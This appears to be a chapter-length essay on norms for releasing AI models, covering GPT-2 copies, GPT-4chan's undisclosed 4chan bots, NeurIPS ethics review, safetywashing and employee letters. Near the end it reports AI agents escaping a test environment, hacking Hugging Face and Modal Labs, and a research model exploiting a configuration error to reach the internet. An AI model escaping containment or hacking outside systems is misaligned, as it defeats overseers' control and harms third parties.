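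Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He found them respectful and learned that the company had debated the matter more than its announcement suggested, but he wasn't convinced. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They mainly discussed the argument that even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, somebody would eventually build a model that was. By then, researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns and not ridiculing anyone who took extra time. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish, though he stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

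He was giving up less than he had thought, because he had learned with OpenAI's help that his copy was far weaker than the original. On a standard test of perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored under 9. In his *Addendum* he guessed that his model was less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published.

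The model's poor quality was probably not Leahy's only reason for withholding it. He believed that its flaws were easy to fix and that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. He also wrote that the failure had if anything encouraged him to publish, since there was now less to fear, but that he had decided against it as a signal of good faith. One commenter suspected that he had been persuaded largely because the argument was made politely, and that the same argument with an insult attached might have made him publish out of spite, a reaction known as reactance. The guess is plausible, though another commenter replied that Leahy had given serious answers to plenty of sneering comments.

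In August, within days of OpenAI's half-size release, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy that performed about as well as the original on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could only work if GPT-2 was hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience of language models had copied it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They added that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. In Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Cohen says the release allowed "an important conversation about security".

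Leahy had come to ask what precedent his release would set, while the Brown pair asked how much danger one more copy would add. The pair's question was sensible, and the answer was probably "very little". But if 100 groups can build a model, each can give the same answer, and it stays true until somebody publishes.

No one knows whether an hour's conversation would have changed their minds. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions, without success. OpenAI complained that it was often unclear whom to approach at an organization about an unreleased model. The kind of persuasion that worked on Leahy requires the two sides to reach each other before a model is released.

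The Brown release came a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's own release came after almost nine, so two people shortened the delay by nearly a third. Other developers had published larger models by November, but OpenAI still completed its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field a full test case.

The early copy seems to have done little harm. Clark says that all the predicted misuses eventually occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later. GPT-2 is therefore a poor test of whether delay protects anyone, though a better test of how long a delay can be expected to last. Clark estimates very roughly that training such a model cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, which means the price halved about every eight months. If it fell steadily, a copy cost less than half as much at the end of the staged release as at the beginning.

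Clark now suspects there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model, because people would have felt less need to "prove us wrong". The Brown announcement, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", shows some of that defiance. But defiance cannot explain every model that the delay provoked. Clark counts the Allen Institute's Grover among them, and Grover's makers had at first withheld their own largest version.

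### Kilcher and GPT-4chan

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and published many of them. He later said that the group weighed each release and withheld some discoveries. In 2021 it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters, about four times as many as the model OpenAI had once thought too risky to publish. Kilcher used GPT-J as the starting point for GPT-4chan.

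Kilcher was a researcher with a popular YouTube channel. He trained GPT-J further on more than three million threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, an anonymous forum known for racism and antisemitism. He then used the new model to run bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board without disclosing that they were machines. In June 2022 he described the project in a video and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

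Hugging Face's staff debated the case and at first kept the model, reasoning that researchers could learn from comparing it with other models, but they switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. They then restricted who could download it, and within days disabled downloads altogether. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said he would have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked. The staff were largely improvising in 2022, and Hugging Face has a fuller content policy today.

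Later that month Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Rob Reich, a political philosopher there, organized a public statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. More than 300 people signed it. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect hate speech. They objected that Kilcher had used his model to deceptively post a mass of mostly hateful messages on a board with links to white-supremacist violence. They held that this deserved censure because it undermined responsible AI research.

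Kilcher called it a prank. He said his bots were mild by the board's standards and that his critics kept claiming harm without pointing to any. He had also kept the bots' code private. Some people who disliked the prank also objected to the statement, because hundreds of signatures against one YouTuber seemed disproportionate when companies deployed systems that affected far more people. Others defended the model as a legitimate object of study.

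Kilcher had a point about the lack of evidence of harm, since it would be hard to show that a few days of bot posts made that board noticeably worse. But that lack of evidence is a weaker answer to the complaint about deception. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a researcher in medical AI, observed that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, because its subjects did not know they were in one.

The affair does not seem to have hurt Kilcher much. He kept his channel and his audience. By the end of 2022 he was helping to lead Open Assistant, an attempt to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. The project attracted more than 13,000 volunteers and published its data and models on Hugging Face, the site that had disabled GPT-4chan. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the project's paper in 2023. Kilcher may have lost invitations or collaborators that nobody else heard about,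 but a penalty that other developers can't detect will hardly deter them.

GPT-4chan stayed available after Hugging Face acted. People had already downloaded it, and copies kept circulating through the Internet Archive and file-sharing networks. Hugging Face did make the model harder for casual users to find. The statement did not contribute to this, because it appeared after downloads from Hugging Face had stopped.

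### When condemnation can work

A reputational sanction works only if critics can identify the person responsible. Kilcher presented the project on camera under his own name, so his critics knew whom to blame. If he had uploaded the model under a pseudonym, they could have condemned only the account, which he could easily have abandoned.

Peer pressure also needs agreement about what the person did wrong. In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether it was wrong to publish a model like GPT-2 or wrong to withhold it, and the Brown graduates could fairly say they were upholding their profession's ordinary values. Most of Kilcher's peers probably agreed that it was wrong to secretly flood a forum with abuse, but they agreed much less about whether it was wrong to put the weights online. The statement focused on the deployment, so someone who published a similar model without running any bots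 could reasonably say that it did not apply to them.

Finally, the developer has to care about the people who disapprove. Leahy did, and had asked for their opinions. Kilcher's income and standing came largely from viewers who had enjoyed the video. Conference ethics rules, which might worry an academic, did not apply to GPT-4chan because he had not submitted it to a conference. Hugging Face had more power over him than the signatories did, but it used that power to block distribution, a form of denial that works whether or not the developer feels ashamed.

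Leahy was the only one of these developers who announced his plans weeks ahead and invited objections, and the only one who changed his mind. The Brown graduates and Kilcher gave the public nothing to respond to until they had released the weights. Leahy's example probably makes persuasion look more effective than it is, because someone who asks to hear the arguments against a release is already partly willing to cancel it.

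### Staged release in 2025 and 2026

Western developers of open-weight models have mostly stopped releasing smaller versions before larger ones. Google released four sizes of Gemma 3 on the same day in March 2025, and Meta released two Llama 4 models together a month later. When OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss, it also released both sizes at once. It had postponed the release in July for further safety tests. Partnership on AI calls this delayed release, in which a developer publishes only once it is satisfied with its precautions. The tests gave some grounds for hesitation, as Zhang reports that the larger model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on a test of practical biological know-how.

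Staging now usually means widening access to one model. The developer first lets people use the model on its own computers, then publishes the weights if nothing goes wrong. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes an early attempt. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. The same paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks at best and sometimes years, so 12 days left very little time for it.

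The idea still has an advocate in Thinking Machines, an American company that published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, so that defenders can find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The general public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company says it might stop at any stage if the evidence did not support going further.

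The company reports that it gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling. It also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, to see what people could do once they had removed the safeguards. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available.

This is the Brown graduates' argument with much better testing behind it, and it has the same weakness. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, and everybody regards 5% as immaterial, the danger doubles after 15 releases without any developer taking a step it considers significant. These figures are invented, but Zhang also warns that such comparisons can mislead when developers do not share a baseline.

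Thinking Machines also chose its own testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which Liang helped write a year before GPT-4chan, recommended that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place in the next round over an unflattering report. The industry has not adopted such a board.

Thinking Machines has said it will publish more detailed criteria, including the conditions under which it would stop. It has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, so a critic who thought it had moved too soon would have trouble naming a rule it had broken.

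## NeurIPS rules and the race for recognition: can safety carry prestige?

The organizers of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, have been writing rules about harmful research since 2020, so critics can point to a written rule when someone breaks it. The organizers also decide which papers to accept, and a NeurIPS paper helps its authors get jobs and grants. The conference is therefore a good place to see whether a profession can make caution prestigious.

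### What earns standing

The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted 24.5% of them, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026) list four criteria: quality, clarity, significance and originality. An unresolved ethical problem can lower a paper's score, and the conference tells reviewers to reward authors who are candid about possible harm. But withholding a model does not make a paper more original or significant.

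Developers who don't write papers compete for benchmark records, downloads and "likes", the public endorsements that users can give a model on Hugging Face. Attention there goes to a few models, and Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that users crowd around a new model and then quickly move on to newer ones. A developer who spends an extra month on safety tests may find that users have already turned to other models.

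### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. This put mild pressure on authors, who did not have to change their research but had to tell their peers what might go wrong with it.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work, and about 10% opted out in this or a similar way. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The statements also leaned positive, with an average of 4.6 uses of synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of synonyms of "negative". Word counts are a crude measure, since an author can mention a harm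 only to dismiss it, but Ashurst and colleagues also point out that authors had a reason to play down harms and little reason to think hard about them. Still, they credit some authors with doing a thorough job.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist that asked, among other things, whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such a discussion in 32.9% of that year's papers. About 90% of authors had written something the year before, so most had probably done so because they had to. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2021 guidance focused on harms and a theorist might have had none to report. Even so, the practice had not become a norm, since about two-thirds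 of papers left it out once the statement was no longer compulsory.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements. Although the conference had asked about harms, 36% discussed benefits. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five papers carried one out. Some authors argued that their work added no harms beyond those already known in their subfield. The Brown graduates had defended their copy of GPT-2 in much the same way, and some ethics reviewers accepted the argument. One reviewer wrote that the possible misuse of an image-generating method was not unique to that method and should not prevent acceptance.

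### Ethics review

The conference also introduced ethics review in 2020. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) reports that if a technical reviewer flagged a paper, a second group with expertise in ethics had to approve it before it could be accepted. The table shows the main-track figures.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
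|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 (only papers with strong technical reviews) | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | Not reported |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the last two rows come from NeurIPS (2023). The 2022 ethics chairs originally counted 419 flagged papers, but they report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) that 103 of these had no apparent ethical problem.

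Rejection on ethical grounds is a very weak threat. An author who submitted a paper in 2021 had roughly a three in four chance of being rejected, but only about a one in 9,000 chance of being rejected on ethical grounds. Authors who wanted to improve their chances therefore had more reason to work on their experiments than on ethical concerns.

The organizers would reply that they never meant to threaten anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe the process as "educational, not prohibitive". In 2021, eight papers were accepted only on condition that their authors dealt with an ethical problem, which all of them did. The reviewers also objected when researchers published attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the operators, which brought the custom of coordinated disclosure into AI research. Some authors may also have dropped a troubling project before submitting it, but nobody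 can count these cases.

Inconsistency among reviewers was a bigger problem. In a 2021 experiment, two committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. In about a quarter of the cases with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer saw an ethical issue. Some technical reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, while others missed papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons. Disapproval is unlikely to deter authors if they cannot predict what the community will object to.

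### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires authors to complete the checklist and rejects papers without one before review, according to its *Paper Checklist* (2026). Authors don't need a separate section on broader impacts and may answer "No" to the question about them. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) justifies its answer by calling itself "a deep benchmark analysis", which has nothing to do with societal impact. Both papers are probably harmless, but a researcher with a dangerous model could fill in the checklist just as quickly.

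The conference's code of ethics is more demanding. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. It also tells them to make code and weights accessible so that outsiders can examine the work. Both requests are reasonable, but an author could cite the second to justify publishing a risky model's weights, and a critic could cite the first to object.

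NeurIPS can impose heavy reputational sanctions for serious violations by revoking a paper's published status, informing the authors' employers and sharing the authors' names with other conferences. It rarely needs to go that far. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says its ethics review is not disciplinary or punitive and reserves rejection for rare cases of gross violation. Past authors whose papers were rejected received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

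The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics review. This is fair, given how many flags are mistaken. But disapproval cannot damage a researcher's standing with peers who never hear about it.

Timing further limits the conference's influence. NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper online before review, and the rule doesn't stop them from posting the model too. The main ethics review period in 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July. If the weights were online by then, an ethics reviewer could still improve the paper but could not recall the model. A developer who never submits a paper, as with GPT-4chan, is not subject to the conference's review at all.

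The rules have nevertheless spread. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review service for language processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. In 2025, one of those conferences began publishing authors' answers alongside accepted papers, as *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced, so anyone can now compare what authors promised with what they did. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, began to require impact statements, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Luccioni and colleagues add that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited NeurIPS as one reason. Although NeurIPS has few punishments, it persuaded other institutions to ask similar questions, and some ask them earlier in a project, when the answers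 can still affect a release.

### What a month's delay costs

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) tries to measure what developers lose by waiting. It borrows its theory from a study of structural biology by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein. Hill and Stein found that the most promising projects attracted the most competitors, who hurried to finish first and did worse work as a result. On Hugging Face, the equivalent of a promising project is a popular base model that many developers rush to modify.

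The researchers collected data on more than 2.5 million models on 3 February 2026. They selected the 100 most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024 and traced the derivatives that appeared within a year of each. After they removed models with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads, 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models remained. They then estimated this relationship, with a further adjustment for the month in which the base model came out:

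log(likes) = constant − 0.0011 × days − 0.0665 × log(rivals) + 0.2988 × log(own downloads) + 0.0597 × log(base model's downloads)

Here "days" is the time between the releases of the base model and the derivative, and "rivals" is the number of derivatives of the same base model released in the same week. If the logarithms are natural, a derivative released 30 days later gets about 3% fewer likes, because e^(−0.0011 × 30) is about 0.97. A delay of 180 days reduces likes by about 18%. A derivative released in a week with twice as many rivals gets about 4.5% fewer.

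One sentence in the paper links shorter release times to weaker recognition, but this must be a mistake, because the results table and the rest of the text both show that later models get fewer likes. The pattern was also fairly stable when the researchers analysed each month's base models separately. Delay had a negative effect in 11 of the 12 months, and crowding did in 10.

Likes measure popularity, and the paper warns that they do not establish technical quality or safety. The data are also observational. Developers who release early may be better known or more skilled, and the equation does not adjust for either.

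Another problem is that the researchers used each model's total likes as of a single day, so a derivative released a month later had a month less to collect them. Some of the 3% may reflect this shorter period rather than a preference for early models. But late models probably lose downloads too, and the equation adjusts for downloads, which would hide part of the real disadvantage of waiting. These errors work in opposite directions, and the paper gives no way to tell which is larger.

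If the estimate is roughly right, a developer would lose little recognition by delaying a release for a short time. If the developer from the simple rule in the first section got its entire benefit of 4 from recognition, a month's delay would reduce that benefit by about 0.13. If it gave its peers' views a weight of 0.5, they would need to disapprove of a hasty release by only 0.26 to make waiting worthwhile, compared with 8 to stop the release altogether.

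This is an average over tens of thousands of derivatives, most of them minor, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory that hopes to be first with a new capability. For such a laboratory, a month could decide who gets the credit. The average also applies only to developers who eventually publish.

### Model cards and their empty fields

Documentation is one safety habit that did catch on. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every model come with a "model card", a short document describing its intended uses, test results and limitations. Hugging Face built model cards into its site, and NeurIPS lists them among its suggested templates.

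In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, using data from 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but only about one card in six covered the model's limitations, a similar share included an evaluation, and about one in fifty gave the model's environmental impact. Developers thus tended to fill in the sections that help people use a model but not those that might put them off.

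The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of these models tended to rise afterwards. The result is modest, but it shows how a norm can spread without punishment, since developers gain users by documenting their models even if nobody would have criticized them for not doing so. This reward may not extend to the limitations field, where an honest entry might drive users away.

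### Prizes, grades and jobs

AI safety research has become a respectable way to build a career. ICLR, another leading AI conference, gave one of its three outstanding paper awards in 2025 to a study showing that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer. AAAI, a large general AI conference, has created a special track for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A young researcher can now gain a reputation by finding a flaw in a model's safeguards, much as a security researcher can by finding a flaw in software.

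These honours go to people who publish work on safety. No such prize exists for a laboratory that decides not to release a model, and one would be hard to award. The judges would need to know that the model was dangerous and that the laboratory would otherwise have released it. A laboratory could also invent a frightening model to win praise for withholding it, as some researchers suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2.

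The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the call for a ban on superintelligence, tries to give companies a reputation to defend. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades leading developers in areas such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. None of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people.

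Several grades had risen since the previous July. OpenAI had moved up from a C, and DeepSeek and Z.ai from an F. The grading may have encouraged these companies to improve, but they may have had other reasons, and part of a grade depends on how much a company chooses to disclose. The low marks of companies known for open weights are harder to interpret, because these companies may be less careful or may just be less concerned with what the index's readers think. A company that rejects the institute's views on superintelligence can easily dismiss its grades, and the index does not cover the thousands of small developers who modify the companies' models.

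Grades and prizes would have more effect if they influenced where people chose to work, because a laboratory can ignore a report more easily than it can replace a leading researcher. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported the following year that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have drawn them, but the company was also growing fast and offered valuable shares and a product that programmers liked, and nobody has separated the effects of these attractions. The threat of losing staff would not influence hobbyists who work alone.

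### Safetywashing

If safety brings prestige, developers will want to look safe, which may be easier than being safe. Richard Ren and colleagues gave a precise version of this worry in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks really measured a model's general capability. If so, a company could make a model more powerful, see its safety scores rise and present the result as progress on safety.

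To check, they collected many language models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each model's scores to one number for its general capability. They calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number across the models. Several correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others, including some measures of bias, did not. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

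The last result matters most for open-weight releases. A new model could score better than its predecessor on truthfulness and ethics and also be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer could honestly advertise those scores, and an audience that rewarded them would be rewarding a more dangerous release.

Safety gained through capability is still safety. If a larger model makes fewer false claims about medicine, patients benefit whatever caused the improvement. But developers already have every commercial reason to make models more capable, so prestige for that kind of improvement adds no incentive. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability and prefer tests on which greater capability alone would not raise the score. Their paper appeared at NeurIPS, so the profession does give some credit to people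 who expose measures that overstate progress on safety.

A second reply is that safety claims made for the sake of appearance can still constrain a company. If a laboratory advertises its model cards and safety tests, critics can hold it to them, and its own staff may take them seriously. But public claims need not change behaviour, as Syria's denials about poison gas showed. They restrain a developer only if outsiders can check them, which is easier with a published model than with most things a company does. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and compare the result with the model card.

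## Open letters, pledges and employee protests, from Project Maven to Pacing the Frontier

Employees and researchers have used open letters, pledges and resignations to try to win promises from AI companies about their future conduct. Such promises are harder to check than a model a company has already published. Most of these employees and researchers had no power to forbid anything, so they relied on companies wanting to keep the respect of the public and their own staff.

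### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. When Google's employees learned that their company was helping, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The letter became public in April 2018 and eventually gathered over 4,000 signatures. About a dozen employees resigned.

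The employees won within two months. Google announced on 1 June that it would not renew the contract, and a week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The contract was small, at $9 million to $15 million according to press reports, although executives had hoped it would lead to much more. That October, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The pledge therefore probably influenced at least one large decision, but Project Maven continued with other contractors.

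In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles, six years and eight months after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Google's staff had lost some of their influence by then. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people, by the organizers' count, over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

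Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in 2026. The Pentagon had labelled their competitor Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories urged their own companies to resist the same pressure, while those companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

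### Three appeals from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute organized the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. At its launch, about 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and other organizations promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons. They also asked governments to outlaw the weapons, but years of talks at the United Nations have not produced a treaty. Most signatories had no plans to build weapons, so the promise barely constrained them. Hassabis signed it, and seven years later he helped announce that Google had dropped its own ban. The announcement did not break his personal pledge, but it removed most of the company's public commitment.

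In March 2023 the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if they would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company that month. No major laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter, and nothing suggests that it had changed his plans.

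Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause had "made little sense back then". He wrote that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He has a point about the research. But the 2023 letter had also proposed using the six months to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and three and a half years later AI companies were still working out how to let auditors in.

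The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban, attracted more than 100,000 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Such a varied list is evidence of wide public concern, but few of the signatories could stop a training run. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government imposed a ban.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

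In 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was a stronger commitment than signing a letter, because Anthropic could stop its own training runs and would itself bear the consequences of a pause.

A public promise gives a company more to lose by changing course, but it can still fail just when the race becomes most intense. To apply the simple rule from the first section with invented numbers, suppose a company gains 4 by continuing to train a risky model and loses 2 through disapproval. It continues. If it has publicly promised to stop, it might lose another 3 through charges of hypocrisy, so it does better by keeping its word. But if a competitor catches up and the value of continuing rises to 6, the company breaks its promise and accepts the criticism.

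Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This may be true, and Anthropic at least changed its promise in public instead of quietly ignoring it. But critics who asked for binding rules had worried about this situation, and the original promise offered no protection once the company decided that keeping it would be a mistake.

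The reversal brought Anthropic bad press, but there is little sign that it did much commercial harm. By November the company was preparing for what could be the largest public share offering in history. Amodei (2026) still says, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether competition is Anthropic's main reason for continuing or only one of several.

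### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, which could make AI advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

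SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

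The letter was easy to sign because it asked for tools to slow AI development without asking anyone to use them yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this wording masterful, since people could support it without agreeing on how serious the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. The signatories did disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

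OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea the same day, though neither agreed to slow down. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for tools, including "the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment.

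John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Whether common knowledge helps depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing against a slower competitor is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a letter cannot solve. But if executives are frightened enough of the technology that racing alone is worth only 2, a company should slow down whenever it thinks its competitor is more than 50% likely to do the same. A letter signed by the competitor's chief scientist could raise that estimate. Inspectors who can confirm that the competitor has slowed down would raise it further.

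### What the letter caused and what the incidents caused

The letter appeared one week after OpenAI disclosed a serious security failure. Because the disclosure came first, some of its effects can be separated from the letter's.

| 2026 | Event | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs | – |
| Late July | Altman says OpenAI has had to pause model training | The Hugging Face breach |
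| 28 July | Employees publish the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorse its aim | AI may soon automate AI research |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same | Faster self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins another training pause | A research model gained internet access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | It had strengthened its security |
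| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-level access for six evaluators | Its September promise |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors | Public scrutiny and the White House Accord |

Security incidents caused the pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He apparently said this before his 28 July podcast interview, in which he suggested the industry might have to pace itself. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, again in the aftermath of the breach.

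The September pause had an even clearer cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Pausing to repair containment does not necessarily mean that a company thinks progress is too fast. The employees had not asked for a pause in any case, so the pauses are not evidence of whether their letter succeeded.

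The letter's influence on Amodei's September essay is harder to judge. He had signed the letter, and his essay borrowed its title and linked to it. But he gave other reasons for changing his mind. AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped build its own successors, and he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The letter probably made it safer for him to speak, since he knew that leading researchers at competing companies would support pacing in principle, but he might have written much the same essay without it.

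Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. This is the best example of a company matching a competitor's pledge, although the breach had given Altman his own reasons to reassure the public. Musk agreed that companies might withhold new capabilities but doubted that research would slow.

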